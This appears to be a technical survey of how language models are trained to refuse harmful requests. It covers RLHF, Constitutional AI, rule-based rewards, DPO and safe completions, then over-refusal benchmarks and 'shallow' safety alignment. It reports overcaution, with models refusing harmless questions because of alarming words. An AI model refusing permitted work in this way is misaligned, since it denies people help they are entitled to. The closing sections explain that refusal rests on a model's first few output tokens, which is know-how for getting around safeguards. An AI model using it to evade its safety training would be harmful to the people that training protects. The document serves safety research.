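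Reinforcement learning brought out a different problem in early versions of the assistant. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. An answer like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to give it at the right time.

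Harmful requests seem fairly easy to recognise. In a separate experiment, the team built a detector that measured how far a request's activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text) lay from those of ordinary requests. After ten examples of harmful requests, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful request higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

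The way workers chose answers added to the excess caution. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so it tended to get worse. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, few good responses to a person with a harmful aim. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objection and trying to talk the person out of the harmful aim. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised other developers to have workers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

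Crowdworkers found the finished assistant much less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness, and still very helpful. The training also raised scores on standard language tests for the versions with 13 and 52 billion parameters, but lowered them for the small versions.

### Replacing the people who judged harm

The assistant still refused too many controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could go on giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic attributed this to its crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion. *Constitutional AI*, published that December, replaced their judgements of harm with those of a language model given a short list of written principles.

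The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. They asked it to criticise its own answer using one of 16 principles, and then to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the wifi example, the model first recommended the app, then wrote in its critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy, and then rewrote its answer as the refusal. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each request, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

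This stage used 182,831 red-teaming prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. The first rewrite nearly always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a rewrite directly. The number of principles had little effect on harmlessness scores, though a longer list made the answers more varied.

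In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A language model then read both, along with a principle such as choosing the answer that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give, and had to pick (A) or (B). Its probabilities for the two letters became the label. If it gave (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, the label would be 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B). For a score gap of $d$ in favour of (A), the loss is then

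$$-0.75 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.25 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If the label had simply named (A) as the winner, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, however doubtful the judgement had been. Labels that kept the doubt worked much better. When the researchers let the judge reason in writing first, it became almost certain of nearly every verdict, and they got the best results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

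The rest of the pipeline was ordinary RLHF. The reward model learned from the judge's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by people. The method removed human labels for harm, but people still wrote the principles, the sample critiques and rewrites that showed the model what to do, and almost a quarter of the red-teaming prompts.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than the ones trained on human judgements of harm. However, Anthropic had changed the rating instructions so that, when two answers were equally harmless, workers had to prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The older models had learned from data that rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement therefore reflects the new standard for a good refusal and doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do. Too much training also made some answers overly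 harsh and led others to include stock phrases telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Llama 2's safety stage

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in 2023 with weights that anyone could download. It kept human judgements of harm but trained a separate reward model on them.

Meta's annotators first wrote harmful requests and good answers to them. Meta told them to address any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then give further information if possible. It collected only a few thousand of these examples, because the model soon wrote safe answers with more detail than the average annotator did. Meta then collected comparisons. Annotators wrote a request they thought might produce an unsafe answer, chose the safest of the model's answers, and recorded whether the answers were safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47%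 and both unsafe in 35%, so most of the comparisons concerned degrees of safety. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

A safety reward model learned mainly from these comparisons and a helpfulness reward model mainly from others, though each also saw some of the other kind. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, the combined score was

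$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a risk tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule uses either the safety score or the helpfulness score, without trading one against the other. Suppose the wifi request has a risk tag, recommending the app scores 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and the refusal scores 0.95 and 0.2. Only safety counts, so the refusal scores higher, 0.95 to 0.1. If the user asks for a soup recipe instead, and every answer is safe, only helpfulness counts and a refusal has no advantage.

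The method depends on risky prompts being tagged. On Meta's test data, 55% of the unsafe answers had a safety score under 0.15, and 89% of the answers below that score were unsafe. If a risky prompt had no tag, almost half of the unsafe answers to it could therefore have been rewarded for being helpful.

Meta also used context distillation, which stores the effect of a prompt in a model's weights so that the prompt is no longer needed. Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a harmful request, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the line. Askell and colleagues had needed a long prompt to get similar behaviour from a base model. The technique could make an already good answer vaguer, so Meta kept the answer generated with the line only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

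Meta tested the effect of adding safety data by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and raising the number of safety samples in steps from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and an average can hide failures on a small group of requests. For example, when Meta tested harmless requests that contained alarming words, the model refused more of them as the safety data increased.

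### Rewarding a particular kind of refusal

OpenAI found that after ordinary RLHF, GPT-4 sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocent requests or hedged too much. An early version would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that they were an illegal or harmful product. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) traced such faults to gaps in OpenAI's instructions to labellers. Without a clear rule, a labeller has to guess how cautious the company wants the model to be.

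OpenAI wrote down rules for when and how GPT-4 should refuse, and used GPT-4 classifiers to apply them during training. These classifiers, called rule-based reward models, received the answer, the rules in the form of a multiple-choice question, and sometimes the prompt. They sorted each answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style such as rambling, disallowed content, or a safe answer that didn't refuse. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe. When a user asked about finding cheap cigarettes, the finished model discouraged smoking but mentioned discount shops and duty-free purchases.

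GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice 29% more often. GPT-4 was also more capable, and more than 50 outside experts had tested it and supplied training data, so these figures don't measure the classifiers' contribution separately. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked.

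*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI study, gives an example of what goes wrong when instructions to labellers leave too much open. Some labellers who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those with the number of an American suicide hotline, which would be no use to people elsewhere. Correcting a mistake like this usually means collecting new labels, but a developer using written rules can change the rule instead.

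Mu and colleagues specified three kinds of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a soft refusal, used for requests such as those about methods of self-harm, the model acknowledges the user's distress but still declines. The third is to comply, including with some requests that involve harmful material, such as classifying hateful text. The researchers had found that language models judge narrow questions more accurately than broad ones, so they broke the policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, for instance that it contains an apology or that it criticises the user's morals. Their largest judge model judged 93.6% of these statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

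The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

$R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is a number from the judge, such as the probability that the answer contains an apology, and $w_i$ is its weight. In the wifi example, suppose $R_{\text{help}}$ is 3 for recommending the app, 0 for a short refusal and 0.5 for a refusal that scolds the user. If the rules add −4, 2 and 0.5, the totals are −1, 2 and 1. The short refusal now scores highest, followed by the scolding refusal and then the recommendation.

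The researchers had a model write good refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed answers to the same prompts, then used these to find weights that put answers in the right order. They labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to refine the judge's instructions.

Their main measure was an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness. The rule-based model scored 97.1, a model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, and a model trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7. The rules therefore added only 1.3 points, and the human judgements apparently lowered the score, probably because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rule-based model did this much less often. A combined score can hide real differences in safety, because a model can make up for dangerous answers by refusing fewer harmless requests.

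### Harm as a limit on helpfulness

Adding together rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness fixes their relative weight before training begins. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) let the weight change during training. Workers ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, the full answer ranked higher on helpfulness and the refusal ranked higher on harmlessness, and the researchers kept both rankings. The workers also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

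The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For one pair, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) - \ln \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' costs and so cannot set a threshold between harmful and harmless answers. The other two terms set that threshold at zero by pushing the costs of harmful answers above it and those of harmless answers below it.

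Training then aims for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost under a limit. It maximises $R - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Suppose that recommending the wifi app has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the app scores 1.5 and the refusal 0.5, so training favours the app. The two score the same at $\lambda = 1$, and with $\lambda = 2$, the app scores 0 and the refusal 2. So if a model gives too many harmful answers, $\lambda$ rises until refusing scores higher.

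Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can stay within the limit even when one answer fails seriously. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Later methods try to address this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence statistical guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

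Human evaluators found Dai and colleagues' model both more helpful and more harmless after three rounds of training than before. The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model they chose partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers. It had more room to improve than a model that already had some refusal training.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

All these methods train at least one extra model to score answers and then run reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both steps by training the chat model directly on preference pairs.

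It starts from the objective that RLHF already uses, which is a high reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that does best on this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

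$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the comparison loss uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair becomes

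$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The formula is the InstructGPT reward model's loss, except that an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since training began.

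Suppose the refusal is the preferred answer to the wifi request and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the app answer a thousand times less likely, the difference inside the brackets is

$$0.1 \times (\ln 10 + \ln 1000) \approx 0.92$$

and the loss falls to 0.34. A thousandfold drop sounds extreme, but an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. In a 50-token answer, it takes only a 13% drop in the probability of each token. Each pair also has a weight in the update, which is largest when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Without this weighting, Rafailov and colleagues found, training could make the model degenerate.

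In the DPO paper's experiments, DPO matched or beat PPO on controlling the sentiment of generated text, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The experiments didn't test refusal. For a developer who wants refusals, the main difference from Safe RLHF is that each pair of answers has only one winner. Safe RLHF can record that an answer is more helpful but also more harmful, and weigh the two during training. With standard DPO, someone has to weigh them beforehand, when deciding which answer to mark as preferred. SafeDPO, a later variant, adds Safe RLHF's safety limit to this simpler kind of training.

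### What developers use now

The main methods from 2022 and 2023 are still in use. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (*RISA*, September 2026), writing on how to correct refusal errors, list preference data, safety data, and critique and revision as the common approaches to safety training. Any particular company's practice may differ from this published research. OpenAI has also published two newer methods: deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and safe completions, which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe.

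The published recipes differ widely in how much data about harm they use and where they use it:

| Recipe | Data about harmful requests | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | 44,000 comparisons by people | Reward model |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | 182,831 prompts with four rewritten answers each; 182,831 comparisons by a model | Supervised fine-tuning; reward model |
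| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | A few thousand example answers; about 100,000 safety samples | Supervised fine-tuning; preference training |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards, 2024 | 518 answers labelled by researchers; 6,700 prompts, including harmless ones | Instructions for the judge model; reinforcement learning |

The two methods that used a language model as the judge needed the fewest human labels for harm. Constitutional AI used none. In OpenAI's study, Mu and colleagues needed only 518 labelled answers because they had a detailed written policy, a judge model able to apply it, and a separate classifier to find suitable prompts. The policy was also simplified, covering only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. They released their code and sample data, so other researchers can check how the rules are turned into a reward.

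Chang and colleagues cite *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which found that adding a small number of safety demonstrations to ordinary instruction data made models safer, but adding too many made them refuse safe prompts.

These methods keep much of the InstructGPT pipeline. Developers still fine-tune on example answers and then train on comparisons, and Constitutional AI, Safe RLHF and DPO use the same formula to turn a gap in scores into a predicted choice. Training also still keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, through either an explicit KL penalty or the DPO loss. PPO and the separate reward model have become optional. The largest change is that a language model with written rules can now make most of the harm judgments that InstructGPT's labellers made by hand.

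Models trained with similar techniques can refuse at very different rates. For the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), researchers wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including human trafficking and self-harm, where refusals raise the score. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. Among other models of the time, Grok 4 scored 51.3, Llama 3.1 405B 21.7, Claude Opus 4.1 15.4, GPT-5 11.3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b 4.8. Hermes 4's developers designed the test and treated most refusals as a fault, so a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. The scores still differ widely, probably in large part because developers made different decisions about what their models should refuse.

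## Why do trained models also refuse harmless requests?

Not every refusal reflects a decision by the developer. Llama 2-Chat originally came with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. With that prompt, it would not say where to buy a can of coke, because it treated the question as one about illegal drugs. In Meta's own tests, it refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. Much of this over-refusal comes from the preference data.

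### How preference data produce needless refusals

Harmful and harmless requests can use the same words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. Suppose a reward model's training data contain 100 preference pairs whose prompts include the word "kill". In 90 of them, the user wants help with violence and the judge prefers a refusal. In the other 10, the request is harmless and the judge prefers an answer.

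A reward model that went by the word alone would do best by giving the refusal a 90% chance of being preferred, which takes a lead of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in score. Its average loss on these pairs would be

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

The Python question contains the word, so refusing it would also score 2.2 higher than answering it, and reinforcement learning would teach the chat model to refuse. Using the rest of the sentence could bring the loss close to zero, but this would lower it by only 0.33 per pair. If the data had 90 harmless pairs to match the 90 harmful ones, the word alone would not help predict which answer was preferred. The loss would then be 0.69, and learning to tell the two kinds of request apart could lower it by about twice as much.

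Judging answers only on harm also gives little reason to mark down a refusal, even a silly one. Meta published its two reward models' scores for answers about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. A version of Llama 2-Chat trained without safety data wrongly but harmlessly described it as a spicy Thai dish, and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version trained with the most safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, and scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. Meta's rule for combining the scores counts only safety when a prompt has a risk tag, so the warning would score higher. Without the tag, helpfulness would decide, and the answer about the Thai dish would score higher.

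The third cause is that the training data has too few comparisons in which a needless refusal is ranked below a helpful answer. The first model Mu and colleagues trained on human safety judgements refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set. They had asked labellers to collect varied answers but hadn't specified how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal to be ranked low. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but it was enough to cause the chat model's needless refusals.

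The researchers fixed the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, but it was still noticeably overcautious, with the F1 score of 91.7 given in the previous section.

### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* tests whether models react to alarming words or to what a prompt asks. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, history, and private facts about fictional characters. Its developers then changed as little as possible in these questions to make 200 unsafe ones, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that complies with everything does well on the first set and badly on the second. These are the shares of prompts that each model refused:

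| Model | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism, including an early version of these results. Without it, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

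*XSTest* attributes refusals of harmless requests to lexical overfitting, meaning that models learn to react to particular words instead of the whole sentence. The paper suggests that words like "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety data, but this couldn't be checked because Meta hasn't published the data. Llama 2 was ten times as large as the Mistral model and generally more capable, so its extra refusals probably didn't come from a weaker grasp of English, which fits this explanation.

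Some of the answers suggest that the models understood the question but refused anyway because it contained an alarming word. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, it objected to harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time.

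The rate of false refusals that Meta measured in Llama 2-Chat depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Meta trained six versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data and used a classifier to count false refusals. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, which Meta wrote to look dangerous but be harmless, it rose from 15% to 27%. Only people who ask borderline questions would notice the increase. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, versions trained with up to 10% of the safety data wrote them. The version with 25% objected first and then wrote some, and those with 50% and 100% wrote none.

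*XSTest* is small, and all its prompts are single English questions. Failures on a group of prompts reveal a specific fault, but a model that passes may still refuse other harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses an automated pipeline to generate many more test prompts. It counts a refusal as over-refusal whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. This covers very safe questions, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and borderline ones, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

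The same model can have very different refusal rates on the two benchmarks. In September 2026, Chang and colleagues reported results for three small open models on 200 prompts from *OR-Bench* and 100 safe prompts from *XSTest*. Qwen3-4B refused 55% of the *OR-Bench* prompts but only 7% of the *XSTest* prompts. Qwen2.5-3B refused 26% and 12%, respectively, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 4% of each. A low refusal rate on *XSTest*, the older benchmark, is therefore weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem. These models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so their rates are a poor guide to those of the largest current models.

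### Grading the form of a refusal

The rule-based rewards that OpenAI developed in 2024 avoid the shortage of pairs. If the model in training refuses a harmless prompt, the judge model detects the refusal and the reward falls, even if nobody has collected a similar example. For harmful prompts, as in the wifi example, the rules also give a higher reward to a short apology than to a scolding refusal.

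The three models behind the F1 scores in the previous section made different mistakes. Mu and colleagues checked refusals of harmless prompts by hand. They also tested the models on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had their judge model look for disallowed content:

| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe requests answered with disallowed content |
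|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human judgements | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules removed most of the needless refusals, but the model trained with them gave disallowed content about twenty times as often as the one trained on human judgements. When measured with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, the rates were 4.8% and 1.2%, a fourfold difference. Which model is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, but the F1 score weights the two equally.

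Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. The style of refusals in conversations about self-harm was poor at first and improved only when the researchers raised the share of such prompts in training. The method also requires behaviour that clear rules can describe, so it suits apologies and scolding better than essay quality.

### Grading the harm in the answer

Training with rule-based rewards still starts by sorting prompts into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue against dividing prompts this way. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused when they reworded it to sound more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. The problem is worst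 for dual-use requests, which seek information with both legitimate and harmful uses, as in much of biology and computer security.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the answer instead. In a supervised stage, the model learns to consult a written policy and then choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model gives the answer a helpfulness score $h$ and another gives it a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

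$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to the fireworks question has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is 0. A bare apology is safe but useless, with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and earns 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures but points to safety standards and offers a checklist for suppliers might have $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, and earn 0.6. For the Python question, the full answer is also safe, so it earns 1, while the apology earns 0.1. A vague refusal is therefore no longer a good choice for either prompt. Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from making up for a safety score of zero, which it could do if they were added.

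To isolate the effect of the reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, its answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and for malicious prompts they scored more than 1 point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

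Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Its unsafe answers were also less serious, and the share rated clearly unsafe was a third lower. GPT-5 beat o3 in similar ways, but those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the comparison between the matched pair is better evidence.

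The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, 1, while one that adds safety education gets 2 and one that adds useful alternatives gets 3. The new training rewards those same additions. The gain on harmless prompts, which matters more for over-refusal, was small.

The method also had drawbacks. In the matched comparison, safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor. Some legitimate users get less information than before. A licensed pyrotechnician who asked o3 the fireworks question would have received the figures, but GPT-5 withheld them. OpenAI's policy still tells the model to decline if a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

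*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and changes what the refusal contains.

### Whether safety and helpfulness must trade off

When developers make a model more or less willing to refuse without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, refusals of both reliably rise or fall together. The safety prompt for Mistral 7B raised full refusals of unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5%, and of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%. Mu and colleagues found a clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when they varied the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer in training. In the other direction, one method that Chang and colleagues tested weakens the influence of safety instructions as the model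 writes. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut needless refusals on OR-Bench from 26% to 7%, but it also cut correct refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 68% to 46%.

Better information about requests can make a model safer and also less likely to refuse harmless ones. GPT-4 refused more of the unsafe questions in *XSTest* than Mistral with its safety prompt did, and fewer of the safe ones. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the chat model became safer and its over-refusals fell by 10%. A larger judge model reduced over-refusals while safety stayed about the same. Safe completions improved both safety and helpfulness on dual-use prompts by changing what counts as a good answer.

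RISA, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, tries to correct both kinds of error without retraining the model. The model first writes its usual answer. Fixed rules then score the prompts they recognise, and for most others a small classifier reads the model's activations and estimates whether the request deserves a refusal. If the model has answered a prompt that looks clearly harmful, RISA substitutes a standard refusal. If it has refused one that looks clearly harmless, RISA asks it to try again with some safety guidance. Otherwise the first answer stands. The percentages below show refusals before and after:

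| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | OR-Bench (harmless) | XSTest, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68 → 90 | 26 → 24 | 12 → 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67 → 98 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 → 95 | 55 → 46 | 7 → 13 |

Correct refusals rose for every model, but the only statistically significant changes in over-refusal were a fall for Qwen3-4B on *OR-Bench* and a rise for Llama-3.2-3B on *XSTest*. A standard refusal is the more reliable of the two corrections because it always works once RISA has chosen it, while a model asked to try again may refuse again. RISA also often failed to request a second attempt when one was needed. On the safe *XSTest* prompts, it requested one for at most 30% of the needless refusals.

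The classifier, which took Qwen3-4B's activations as input, scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 98% of the time, although the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*. The model therefore already contained the information needed to separate most of these requests, but its training had not taught it to act on it. About half of the 1,188 prompts used to train the classifier were harmless ones that sounded risky, the kind of example that preference data often lack.

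Some of the conflict would remain even if a model understood every prompt perfectly. *XSTest* suggests that it may be worth refusing some harmless requests about fiction if that stops people from disguising harmful ones as stories. The shop owner's question about shoplifting is a similar case, since a thief could ask it in the same words. OpenAI's newer policy allows only a broad overview of well-known methods in response to questions about criminal tactics. That would probably be enough for the shop owner and of little use to the thief, but a security consultant who needs the details would have to look elsewhere.

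## What shows that refusal depends on the first words of an answer?

Alarming words in a prompt can trigger a refusal, and the first words of the answer then seem to determine much of what follows. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to two small chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and a chat version of Google's Gemma-7B. The Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers argued that most of the models' safety depends on these refusal prefixes.

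They call a model's safety alignment shallow if safety training has changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Deep safety alignment would also change the later predictions, so that the model could return to a refusal after a harmful start.

Ordinary tests can't easily tell the two apart. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

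$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose a base model gives these factors the values 0.8 and 0.5, so that the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. Safety training that lowers only the first factor, to 0.001, cuts the total to 0.0005, and a tester would have to send the request about 2,000 times to see the harmful answer once. But the second factor is still 0.5. If a harmful first token gets into the text for any reason, the rest follows half the time, exactly as in the base model. Deep alignment would have lowered the second factor too.

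*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) states the idea as two conditions. The model behaves well over the first few tokens, and after some position $t_2$ its predictions are almost those of the base model:

$$\lVert p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) - p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for } t > t_2$$

The dot stands for every possible next token, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The paper argues that ordinary training tends to produce this result, because most of the learning signal falls on the tokens that begin a refusal. Neither definition specifies how many tokens count as "few", so shallowness is a matter of degree.

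### Giving a base model the start of a refusal

Qi and colleagues first tested what a refusal prefix does in a model with no safety training. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, wrote the opening words of each answer themselves, and let the model continue. These are the harmfulness rates, again judged by GPT-4, for three of the five openings they tried:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
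|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the chat versions had rates of 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. Five words made the base models about as safe as the chat models, at least by this measure. The weights were the same in every row, so the opening must account for the drop. Qi and colleagues attribute it to a pattern that a base model has learned from ordinary text, where people who write that they cannot do something seldom go on to do it. "I apologize" on its own probably worked less well because it leaves more room for other continuations.

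The test shows that a refusal prefix is enough to prevent most harmful answers. It doesn't show that a prefix is all the chat models learned, since safety training could have taught them much more. A low harmfulness rate is also weak evidence of the quality of the answers, because a base model that apologised and then went off topic would score as well as one that explained its objection.

### Where training changed the predictions

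To see what safety training had changed in the chat models, the researchers needed a text on which to compare each one with its base model. They used harmful answers to the same 330 requests, which they had obtained from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$, both models received the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and the researchers calculated

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

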